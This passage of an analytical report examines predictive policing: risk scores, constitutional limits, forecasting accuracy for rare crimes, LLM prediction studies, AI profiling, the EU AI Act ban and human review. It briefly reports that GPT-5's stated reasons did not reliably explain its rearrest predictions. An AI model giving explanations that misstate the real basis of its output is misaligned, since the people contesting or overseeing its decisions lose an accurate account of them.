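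A risk score alone is poor evidence of what someone is doing now. Hollywood told the workshop that people in the top tier of Chicago's later model had a predicted 27–35% chance of shooting someone or being shot in the next 18 months. Spread evenly over that period, a 35% chance is about 1 in 1,600 per day, which includes the chance of being the victim. A high score might be better evidence that someone is carrying an illegal gun, but the model did not predict gun carrying.

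In Los Angeles, officers heard that they could stop and interview people solely for being on the chronic offender list. Ferguson argued that such a stop is unconstitutional unless the officer also has reasonable suspicion of a crime.

Whether a score can count alongside other facts is a harder question. Courts consider all the circumstances together and let officers rely on probabilities. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld the stop of a truck whose registered owner had lost his licence, although the officer had not seen who was driving. By the same reasoning, an officer who sees what might be a gun under a man's jacket could argue that the man's high score makes it more likely to be an illegal gun.

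Ferguson thinks a score should not count even as one factor, and there are good reasons to agree. The inference in *Glover* was about an offence in progress, whereas a score covers months or years. A score built on arrests also adds little if the officer already knows about the arrests, and a court that considered both would count them twice.

R Street calls *United States v. Curry* a "prediction-driven stop". In 2017, officers were patrolling a housing project in Richmond, Virginia, because of recent shootings there. They heard gunfire, stopped several men walking nearby and found a gun on one of them, Billy Curry. In 2020 the full Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld a ruling that prosecutors could not use the gun as evidence, because nothing had tied Curry to the shots. The judges argued about predictive policing in their separate opinions, although no algorithm had picked Curry out. The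 case suggests that police can't treat everyone in a high-risk place as a suspect, but it does not decide how much weight a personal score should have.

The rule may also protect people less in practice than on paper, because an officer who acts on a score can often give another reason. If nobody in court knows about the score, a judge can't rule on whether it justified the stop. American police may lawfully stop a driver for a genuine traffic violation whatever their real motive. Laperruque describes AI-prompted stops, including some by the Border Patrol, in which the real reason emerged only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. Police in Pasco used long grass as a similar pretext.

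### The presumption of innocence

Strictly, the presumption of innocence requires the prosecution to prove guilt at trial, so a risk score does not violate it. Opponents of forecasting usually mean more broadly that the state should not impose burdens resembling punishment on people without proving that they did something wrong. Ari Bargil, one of the lawyers in the Pasco case, objected to "punishing people we think might be criminals in the future". This objection is strong against a programme that aimed to drive people from their homes, but much weaker against one that offers them jobs.

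Scores can also undermine an acquittal. Ferguson told the workshop that an arrest records only a suspicion that no court has tested. If a jury finds a man not guilty but the arrest stays in the model, his score is as high as if the jury had convicted him. Chicago's inspector general criticised the police for attaching consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction.

An arrest that didn't lead to a conviction may still help predict who will be shot, as arrest records did in Heller and colleagues' study. It could therefore be reasonable to use such arrests to decide whom to help, even if it is unfair to prosecute people more aggressively because of them.

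### What a person needs to contest a score

People can't challenge being on a list unless they know they are on it. Suleiman spent more than 30 months trying to find out whether he was on the Matrix, and got an answer only after starting legal proceedings. Police have some reason for secrecy, since telling an active gang member that he is listed might expose an informer. The 2022 settlement sensibly let people ask whether they had been listed, allowed police to refuse only for limited reasons, and had the ICO review refusals on request. But this helps only people who think to ask, and Liberty warned that hundreds might never learn that police had held data on them. The police planned to destroy the data in February 2025, a year after closing the Matrix, so anyone who had not asked by then probably lost the chance to find out.

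The person also needs to know which facts police used and how those facts affected the score. A man who learns only that his score is 400 has nothing to dispute. In Los Angeles, basic facts about the programmes came out only after years of litigation over public records.

People who are told why they were flagged can ask for corrections. Some errors are straightforward, such as an arrest that belongs to someone else, which can easily happen when software matches records without certainty that they describe the same person. The forecast itself is much harder to dispute. If a model gives a man a 10% risk of being shot and nobody shoots him, that does not show the forecast was wrong, because a 10% risk means that about nine in ten people like him will not be shot. An appeal therefore has to focus on whether the data are right, whether the police followed their own rules, and whether the response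 was justified.

Finally, when a person is removed from a police database, every copy of their entry has to be deleted too. London boroughs have kept informal lists, so a person can be taken off the official database and still be watched. Schools, landlords and other agencies may also keep the data police sent them, so police need a record of who received it to have those copies deleted.

### Would officers do the same without a list?

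Conditional supporters can reply that officers would do the same without a formal list. There is some evidence for this, since London boroughs kept unofficial lists alongside the formal one, and several Los Angeles divisions took names from officers' informal suggestions. A formal programme also leaves records that can be used to challenge it. The Institute for Justice could use emails, performance reviews and hundreds of hours of video against the Pasco sheriff, and the ICO had a database to inspect. A family harassed by one officer with a grudge would usually have much less evidence to show a court.

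But formal lists also extend the harm. Because of Pasco's list, deputies repeatedly went to the homes of people they might never have thought of visiting. In Newham, one email exposed 203 people, which no officer's private suspicions could have done. Nobody has compared how people fare under formal and informal lists, so the reply does not show that formal lists are less harmful. It better supports requiring police to record and justify every list they keep, including those made without an algorithm.

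Public opinion is more favourable to algorithms than these cases might suggest. Scott Mourtgos told the workshop about a large, representative survey by Schiff and colleagues (2023), which found that people support algorithmic policing and crime prediction. Support was much higher for use by local agencies than by the federal government. The researchers had expected more support for using algorithms to detect officer misconduct than to predict crime, but found no difference.

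Hollywood, by contrast, told the same workshop that programmes aimed at individuals cause considerable fear, because people's "gut reaction" is that the programmes punish someone for a crime that has not happened. Both may be right if people like the general idea of prediction but dislike particular lists once they learn how police use them. Also, most people who answer a national survey will never be on a list. Opinions of the police already differ between groups. MOPAC reports that 63% of Black Londoners agreed that the police treat everyone fairly, compared with 76% of Londoners overall. We would learn more about how the lists harm people from a survey of those who had been flagged and their families.

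## What would far more capable AI change?

More capable AI would probably forecast people's behaviour better, mainly because it can use messages, transcripts and case notes that older models do not use. But murder and other rare acts would remain very hard to forecast, and a better model cannot recover offences that nobody recorded. The bigger change may be that AI makes it cheap to search for suspicious behaviour among millions of people. Some agencies already do this without publishing how often they are right.

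### How accurate a forecast of a rare act must be

Suppose 100 people in a city of 1,000,000 will commit some grave act in the coming year, and a model flags 90 of them. Its precision depends on how many other people it flags.

| False positive rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
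| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

With a false positive rate of 1% among the 999,900 people who will do nothing, police would get about 10,000 wrong names along with the 90 right ones.

Putting the same arithmetic in terms of odds makes it easier to compare with existing models:

odds after being flagged = odds beforehand × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

The odds that any given resident is one of the 100 are about 1 to 10,000. In the third row, the ratio of recall to the false positive rate is 9,000, which raises the odds to 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%. For the 500 people whom the Chicago model ranked most likely to be shot, the ratio was only about 23. Those 500 included just 3% of the victims the model had scored, and the ratio usually falls as recall rises.

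Ranking scores, on which random guessing gets 50%, show the same gap. If the risk scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, even the first row of the table requires a ranking score of about 99.5%, and the third requires 99.98%. Researchers generally regard 70% as good for predicting reoffending, according to *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025).

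Police could make the task much easier by considering only people already at high risk. If 100 people in a group of 10,000 will commit the act, a false positive rate of 1% gives a precision of 48%. Screening the whole city would require a false positive rate of 0.01% to reach about the same precision. Narrowing the search therefore has about the same effect on precision as a hundredfold reduction in the false positive rate, although it misses anyone outside the group.

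### What AI could learn from text

Past evaluations are a poor guide to what AI could do, because most of the tools they tested are simple. According to *Man and machine* (2026), which covers AI in judicial decisions, advanced machine learning still seems to be rare in real assessments of crime risk. Existing tools also rely mostly on facts that fit in a table, such as age and past arrests, but evidence of a feud is more likely to appear in a text message or an outreach worker's notes.

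Nath and colleagues tested how much text can improve predictions of who will return to custody. They used more than 200,000 short notes that residents of low-security correctional facilities in the American Midwest wrote to one another as part of their therapy. Between 22% and 25% of the residents returned to custody within three years. A model that used only what the facilities knew when residents arrived had a ranking score barely above 50%. With the notes, the score was 70–72%, which is similar to published scores for COMPAS.

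The language model in that study, BERT, is several generations old, so a current one might do better. But the gain was large partly because the arrival records revealed so little. The residents were also writing to each other, and might have written differently if they had known a model would use their notes to estimate their risk.

*Computational Clinical Judgment* (Laqueur and Copus, 2026) tested how well seven language models could judge the risk of rearrest from transcripts of 113 parole hearings. It compared them with a conventional model trained on 4,000 cases and 91 administrative variables. GPT-5 outperformed the conventional model without any training on arrest outcomes, but 113 hearings are too few to measure its lead precisely. GPT-5 also had the transcripts, which the conventional model lacked, so the test doesn't show how much of the lead came from better reasoning.

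In a child welfare test that was also based on written referrals, ChatGPT predicted more accurately than the average of 581 social workers on 11 of 12 cases, but the difference was not statistically significant (*Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (2026)).

Language models have done worse when they were given no new material. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to the variables already on file, though those variables were poor predictors. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested four models on survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. All four predicted life satisfaction less accurately than ordinary regression did, and their errors were largest for the least satisfied people. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) found that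 language models alone were no better than people or COMPAS at predicting reoffending.

Several of these models are now old, so current ones may do better even on tabular data. Still, the pattern suggests that AI's main advantage so far is that it can use information older methods couldn't. If so, police would have to collect more private information about people to get much better forecasts.

### Births, marriages and other life events

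Two studies from 2026 tested language models on ordinary life events, which are far more common than serious violence and much better recorded. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. They cut off each history at a random point and had the model predict the next event, such as a marriage or a new job, and the person's age when it happened.

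The other study was a competition in the Netherlands. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used a detailed survey, and others used government records covering about six million people. The competition scored entries by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect prediction.

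| Task | Language model | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, next event | 61.6% correct | 58.2% correct |
| Germany, next event and age | 35.3% correct | 15.0% correct |
| Netherlands, birth within three years (government records) | F1 of 0.57 | F1 of 0.59 |

The German model's advantage was mostly in timing. Liu and colleagues' abstract reports a threefold improvement in predicting event and age, but the result in their table is about 2.4 times that of the best alternative. Some of the events also follow a fixed order, such as the end of military service, which almost always comes after its start. No such rule links a man's record to a shooting.

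In the Netherlands, the best model using government records identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it flagged had one. That accuracy is useful for an event that happened to 15% of the population. If the event happened to 1 person in 10,000, then at the same recall and false positive rate, only about 1 in 1,400 flagged people would be a true case.

The best survey model scored higher, with an F1 of 0.76, although it learned from far fewer people. A simple model using only people's answers about whether they intended to have a child scored 0.64. These stated intentions were more useful for prediction than the official records of millions of people. Police can't survey people about whether they intend to commit murder, but some people reveal such plans in messages.

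### The case for a ceiling

The best-known evidence that lives are hard to predict is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Its organisers used data from six rounds of interviews with more than 4,200 American families over 15 years. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as a teenager's school grades or whether the household had suffered material hardship. All performed poorly, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts. The best did only modestly better than a regression with four variables.

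Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 484 from the same study. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models per outcome on data from birth to age nine and measured success by R², the share of the variation between people that a model accounts for.

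The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But the complex models had a median advantage of only 0.01 over a single-variable model, consistent with the small gain from complex models in Chicago.

These results don't show that AI must fail at the same task. Cantrell and colleagues used data from 2,121 families, left a six-year gap between the last data and the outcome, and did not test language models or other recent methods. A police force with this week's messages would have much more recent information than a survey taken years earlier provides.

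The argument for a ceiling also has a more general basis. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the same study to find out why predictions had gone wrong. They combined what they learned with a standard way of dividing up a model's error, which can be written as:

average squared error = variation among people who look identical in the data + error in learning the pattern

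A stronger model, or more cases to learn from, can reduce only the second part. More information about each person can reduce the first part, but not to zero if the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet. Two men may have identical records and send similar messages today, but one of them may lose a friend in a shooting next month. Whether he then retaliates may depend on who is with him and whether he finds his rival. If he fires, a difference of a few inches can determine whether he kills his rival or misses. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that we should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

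It is unclear how low the ceiling on predictive accuracy is. Sivak and colleagues estimated it for births by simulating a population in which births depended only on age, relationships, intentions and biological chance. They treated the month of conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure as random. A model given everything except those random events would have an F1 of 0.88 to 0.96 on the government records. The best entry achieved 0.59, so this kind of chance explains only part of the shortfall.

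But getting closer to that ceiling may be difficult. Adding data on more than about 100,000 people barely improved the best model using government records, and the top five models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. There seems to be no comparable estimate of the ceiling for violence, which depends more on what other people do.

The limit on accuracy also depends on how far ahead the forecast is made. It may be impossible to predict which of 500 men will be shot over the next 18 months. Predicting that one of them is in danger tonight could be much easier if he has just posted a threat and received a reply. More capable AI might therefore improve short-term warnings more than the long-term scores that police have used so far, but only if it monitored people's communications continuously.

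### Models that simulate a particular person

Some researchers are trying to simulate individuals by giving a language model information about someone and asking it to answer as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results from simulations based on interviews. The researchers who ran the simulations divided each one's accuracy by how consistently the real person answered the same questions two weeks apart. A score of 1 would mean that the simulation predicted the person's answers as well as their own earlier answers did.

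The simulations based on interviews scored 0.83 on a general social survey, but simulations with only demographic facts scored 0.74, so the interviews added only 0.09. The interview-based simulations scored only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices instead of stating opinions.

More personal data does not always improve accuracy. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports another set of simulations, in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographic facts alone and 0.757 with up to 500 of the person's own earlier answers. According to the paper, the extra answers may still have improved the correlation between simulated and real responses.

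In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), that correlation was 0.46 on one questionnaire, and the simulated people's answers matched the questionnaire's definition of good practice more closely than the real people's did. A simulation with this fault might also underestimate how often people break the law. None of these studies tested predictions of crime, so they provide little support for using a simulated person as evidence about a real one.

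### Biased labels and missing records

A stronger model can correct some faults in its data if someone tells it how the data was produced. One such fault arises when past decisions changed the outcomes the model learns from. For example, outreach workers in a city might have helped mostly young men, halving the risk of being shot for those they helped.

| | Risk without help | Share who got help | Recorded rate of shootings |
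|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 10% | 80% | 6.0% |
| Older men | 8% | 10% | 7.6% |

A model trained on the recorded rates would rank the older men as at higher risk. If the city then moved its help to them, more young men would be shot. The usual remedy is to train the model only on men who did not get help, which in this example would recover the true risks of 10% and 8%.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models apply this remedy when asked to build a prediction model. Without a hint, the newest models applied it in 23% of their responses about child welfare, 2% about healthcare and 78% about employment. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, they mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in their code.

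With full instructions, the rate rose to 99–100%, and the newest models usually needed only a simple description of how decisions affect outcomes. AI could therefore help a careful analyst avoid this mistake, but less careful analysts may not notice it. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86% of choices about how to set up an analysis.

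The remedy works only if the records capture every difference between the men who got help and the men who didn't. In READI they probably didn't, because outreach workers knew of dangers that weren't in the police records. No amount of computing power can recover such facts from the records alone.

The same limit applies to arrests, which reflect police attention as well as offending. A stronger model might even learn the pattern of that attention more precisely, so it would not remove the feedback loop. AI could help by extracting better labels from hospital notes or victims' accounts, but only for offences that someone described.

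### What better forecasts would do for the response

Better forecasts would make more expensive help worthwhile. Halving the risk of being shot for the 500 people on Chicago's list would be worth about $190,900 per person. If AI could identify a group in which 50% would later be shot, rather than 16.6%, halving their risk would be worth $575,000 per person. A city could then afford, for example, to move someone out of danger instead of only offering a job.

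However, a better forecast does not make the help more effective or persuade a man to accept it. READI's outreach workers often couldn't find the men its model selected. More capable AI might find their current addresses more easily, but it is hard to see how it would give those men a reason to trust the workers.

AI may also make a score harder to contest. Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions of rearrest. Someone who rebutted those reasons might therefore not address the real basis of the score. Berk's method of changing one fact to see whether the forecast changes could still work, though it is harder to apply to a transcript than to a table.

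Equally accurate models can also disagree about the same person, so the choice between them can decide whether a prisoner counts as high-risk. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines this problem in RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The paper proposes a "lowest-risk policy", which would settle disagreements in the prisoner's favour. Greater accuracy would reduce the problem only if it made the models agree more about individuals.

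### The cost of profiling everyone

Even if forecasts don't improve, AI makes it much cheaper to gather information about a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested agents that search the web to identify the person behind an anonymous online profile, at $1 to $4 per profile. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) reports that an agent can assemble a detailed profile of someone for the price of a cup of coffee, and that the result is better than what human experts produce.

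Profiling every resident of a city of 1 million at $4 each would cost $4 million. Chicago received $3.8 million in federal grants for a programme that scored about 400,000 people using records the police already had. The comparison is rough, because people differ in how much they reveal online and police would have other costs. But money would no longer be a reason for police to profile only people they already suspect.

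Cheap profiling encourages agencies to screen more people, which produces more mistakes even if the model is just as good. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, screening 10,000 people wrongly flags about 10 of them, and screening 50 million wrongly flags about 50,000. The share of flags that are correct also falls, because most of the additional people are at very low risk.

### Drivers flagged by the US Border Patrol

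The US Border Patrol already screens drivers on this scale. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a network of cameras that records the number plates of millions of drivers. An algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route, and agents can then ask local police to stop them. Drivers have attracted suspicion for using back roads, driving a rental car or making a short trip to the border region.

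Local officers usually give another reason for the stop, such as speeding. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone, after the Border Patrol said his truck might contain contraband. They found none but arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the employer estimates that clearing the driver's name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

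The only accuracy figures in the investigation are recollections, and they conflict. A former agent in California said the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. In 2022 a Texas deputy searched the car of Alek Schott, whom federal agents had flagged after an overnight business trip, and found nothing. The deputy said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

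The 85% and the one in ten could both be true, but of different places or kinds of stop. To assess the system, researchers would need to know how many drivers it flags, how many of those drivers police search, and how often the searches turn up contraband. They would also need the results of ordinary searches on the same roads to tell whether the algorithm adds anything. Even then, search records could not show how many smugglers the system misses.

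Gaps in the data can also make innocent people look suspicious. In September 2025, an officer who said he was with the FBI stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip because of her travel patterns. She said the officer thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans because his system had no record of her car there, and that he relaxed after she showed him a pamphlet from a museum she had visited (Stanley, 2026, *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns "Suspicious"*).

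The Border Patrol also uses financial data. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units pass intelligence to local police, who stop people without suspecting them of any specific crime. Gizmodo reported that in one Montana stop, the officer could cite an obstructed number plate while the financial analysis stayed hidden. 404 Media identified such teams in the Spokane and Laredo sectors, and the agency, which has 20 sectors, declined to say whether there are others. No accuracy figures for these teams seem to be public.

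Better AI would not prevent officers from hiding an algorithm's role in a traffic stop from the courts. It might make the secrecy easier to defend, because police could point to more successful searches. Drivers stopped by mistake would still have no way to learn why.

### Number plates and murder prediction in Britain

British police have a similar tool for searching number-plate records. Liberty Investigates' *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys* describes a "find and profile" app, developed with help from the AI company Faculty. It was the first app on a national platform of digital tools for police forces. Xavier L'Hoiry, a Sheffield University researcher who has studied the camera network, said most people would accept targeted surveillance of "bad actors" but that indiscriminate use was alarming. As with the American programmes, there seem to be no published figures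 on how many of the journeys it flags involve a crime.

Britain's homicide prediction project began in January 2023 as a collaboration between the Ministry of Justice, the Home Office and two police forces. The documents Statewatch obtained describe the project as exploring how well the ministry's data could assess homicide risk, but they also refer to "future operationalisation". They do not specify what officials would do about a high score, and Statewatch's account of them includes no accuracy figures.

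Precision would probably be very low because homicide is rare. England and Wales have roughly one homicide a year for every 100,000 people. If the project covered 500,000 people who were 20 times as likely as average to kill, about 100 of them would do so in a year. If the model separated killers from others as well as the Chicago model separated its top 500 from everyone else, only about 1 in 220 of the people it flagged would kill someone that year. It would also miss nearly all of the 100 killers.

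More capable AI could improve on this, but it would need to do so by a very large factor to justify a serious restriction on anyone. The ministry's own research also found that the models in OASys, the system prison and probation staff use, were less accurate for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white ones.

### When AI companies report their users

Chatbot companies hold the kind of information that was most useful in the Dutch competition, because some users tell a chatbot what they intend to do. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine conversations in which its systems detect a plan to harm others. The company may refer a case to police if the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

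That June, OpenAI had banned a user's account over violent content but decided the case did not meet its threshold for contacting police. In February 2026, the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later said it would report such an account under its revised rules.

The case shows the harm that can follow a missed warning, but where the threshold should be also depends on how many other users write similar things and never hurt anyone. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its software detects 90 of them with a false positive rate of 0.01%. It would also flag about 10,000 other people, including novelists and people describing thoughts they would never act on. Reviewers could dismiss many of these cases by reading the conversations, which is an advantage over a list of arrest scores. No company seems to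 have published how often its reports to police proved justified.

A specific plan is also better grounds for police action than a forecast, because it is evidence of what the person intends and not only of what similar people have done. Companies' reports would become more like forecasts if they began to include users whose conversations merely resembled those of past attackers. People might then stop discussing violent thoughts with chatbots, and companies would lose some of the warnings they now receive.

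## Which safeguards have worked, and which would hold for stronger AI?

Scrutiny by outsiders with access to a programme's files has the best record. It helped end or change lists of flagged people in Los Angeles, London and Pasco County, though only after police had used them for years. Human review of risk scores has had little lasting effect in the courts where researchers have measured it. The European Union's ban on some forecasts of offending is too new to judge. No police force seems to have tested a list of flagged people in a sound trial before using it.

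### The bans in Santa Cruz and the European Union

In 2020 Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing, according to R Street. Its police had already stopped using the software in 2017, so the ban mainly prevents a return to it. No study seems to have measured how either step affected crime. The patrol trials suggest any effect would be too small to detect in one small city.

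Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict the risk of someone committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their "personality traits and characteristics". The ban covers only forecasts about people, and it does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

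Much depends on the word "solely" in the AI Act's ban. Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, adding other information to a profile takes a system outside the ban only if that information is "real, substantial and meaningful". The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice will have the final word.

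In the guidelines' examples, police may not use AI to predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, marital status and type of car. They probably also may not rate a child as a future offender because a sibling or friend has a high score. But if police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because the pair discussed buying weapons in an online chat group, police may use AI to combine crime maps with number-plate records of the suspects' cars. The Commission also allows a tool that uses criminal history, age, income and employment to help a judge decide on pretrial detention. This tool is much like the systems that Wang and colleagues consider illegitimate by default.

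The Act did not apply to the American and British programmes in the table, but its wording and the guidelines suggest how it would apply to similar ones in the EU.

| Type of programme | Would the article ban it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of likely crime, such as PredPol's | No | They forecast places |
| A model of who will be shot, such as Heller and colleagues' | No | It does not predict who will offend |
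| Chicago's later scores for everyone recently arrested | Possibly | They partly predicted who would shoot someone, but they drew on arrest records |
| A custody tool such as HART | Probably not | Police already have grounds to suspect the person, and an officer decides |
| A points list such as Operation LASER's | Probably not | Fixed rules written by people do not count as AI |

The last row shows a serious gap, because the best-documented harms came from points lists and staff judgement. Other laws, including data protection law, still apply to such lists. The ban can also cover a map if police use it to judge individuals, for example by raising a man's score because he lives in a high-crime area.

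The ban is based on the principle that people should be judged on what they have done, so more accurate models would not weaken the case for it. But they might make the ban easier to avoid, because an AI that reads someone's messages will often find something that looks like a fact linked to a crime. Police could then argue that the forecast is no longer based solely on profiling. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines do not clarify where national security ends and law enforcement begins.

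### Enforcement of the EU ban

Regulators could enforce the ban only from 2 August 2026, 18 months after it took effect. Most of the member states consulted for the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published that May, saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, partly because they had little experience of applying it. National authorities are responsible for most systems (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the official list of contact points (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

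No action against a crime-prediction system seems to have been announced so far. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices in September, according to its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). Those inspections did not cover the ban on predicting offences, because the country's data protection authority is responsible for that ban, according to the agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*.

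Data protection authorities may find the job difficult. In October the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (2026) reported that both they and the police need clearer guidance, training and more resources to apply existing data protection rules. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a page on a legal reference site, but each country decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, so the penalties may not worry police much.

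Police forecasting tools that fall outside the ban usually count as "high-risk", so they need trained human overseers, among other safeguards. The European Commission confirmed in the same announcement that the EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay affects systems already in use. Police in several German states run automated data analysis, and Pfeffer (2026) argues in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that such tools will usually be high-risk. Rohrbach (2026) writes in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that bills to give the federal police the same powers leave important questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

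### Do people correct a risk score, ignore it or defer to it?

Nearly every set of proposed safeguards includes a human who makes the final decision. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from courts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw the Public Safety Assessment at the first hearing for a randomly selected group of defendants. The assessment uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss court or be arrested again.

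Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Showing the judge the score made little overall difference to the decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. It may have led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky, but the evidence for this was only suggestive.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used the same trial to compare decisions about cash bail, which a defendant must pay to go free. They counted a decision as wrong if it demanded cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, or released someone who then got into trouble. The score did not make the judge more accurate. Automatically following either the score or a large language model would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. Following the score would also have meant unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white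 ones. The trial took place in one county, so judges elsewhere may respond differently.

Megan Stevenson's 2018 study covers many more judges but is not randomized. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Stevenson examined more than a million cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have gone free at once without paying. Fewer than a third of defendants did, and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

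In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason is that judges remained lenient toward young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk largely because of their age. This leniency was not necessarily a mistake, since many people think the young are less to blame for their actions.

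Judges in Dane County ignored the risk score, those in Kentucky gradually abandoned it, and those in Virginia overrode it when it conflicted with their own idea of justice. This does not show that they could tell which scores were wrong.

Police officers may behave differently from judges, who have a hearing, a defence lawyer's arguments and time to think. An officer who sees an alert on a screen may have only seconds. No trial seems to have tested how officers respond to scores about people. In Chicago, one commander greatly overestimated how many people with a score were linked to gangs. A reviewer who misunderstands a score this badly is unlikely to catch its errors.

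A reviewer's usefulness also depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose two models each flag 100 people, and a reviewer dismisses 80% of the mistaken flags but also 20% of the correct ones.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 correct, 90 mistaken | 8 correct, 18 mistaken |
| Strong model | 90 correct, 10 mistaken | 72 correct, 2 mistaken |

The same reviewer removes 72 mistaken flags and only two correct ones with the weak model, but eight mistaken flags and 18 correct ones with the strong model. Human review therefore becomes a less useful check on accuracy as models improve, unless reviewers have information the model lacks. Reviewers can still check how police act on a forecast, because even with a perfect forecast, an officer would have to judge whether visiting someone's home at midnight is fair.

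Human review has worked with a weak system in Europe's screening of air passengers. Software checks booking records for possible terrorists and serious criminals, and a person must examine every match. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice noted that at least five in six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. As European Commission guidelines point out, the court required reviewers to use objective criteria. It also barred self-learning systems that could change their own criteria without human review, partly because people might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged them. This concern would apply more strongly to a modern language model.

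### Outside audits and disclosure

Four programmes that listed people ended after outsiders had investigated them, but it took years.

| Programme | Began | Major outside investigation | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago's list | 2013 | RAND, 2016 | 2019 |
| Operation LASER's list, Los Angeles | 2011 | Police commission's inspector general, 2019 | 2019 |
| Pasco County's list | 2011 | Tampa Bay Times, 2020 | 2024 settlement |
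| London's Gangs Matrix | 2012 | Information Commissioner's Office, 2018 | 2024 |

Some investigations had a clearer effect than others. A month after the audit in Los Angeles, the police chief announced plans to scrap the list, which is good evidence that the audit mattered. R Street also credits Chicago's inspector general with ending the list there, but the inspector general's advisory came out in 2020, after the programme had closed, though the police may already have known what it would contain. The Los Angeles department dropped PredPol in 2020. Its inspector general had found too little data to show that the software reduced crime, but the chief's stated reason was the pandemic's effect on the budget.

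The table also leaves out any list that nobody investigated, so it can't show how often outside scrutiny happens. Reporters in Pasco and campaigners in Los Angeles had to find out for themselves what the police were doing. Britain has a standard form for public bodies to disclose their algorithms, but police forces don't have to use it and had published only two completed forms as of 2025, according to Jorgensen and colleagues.

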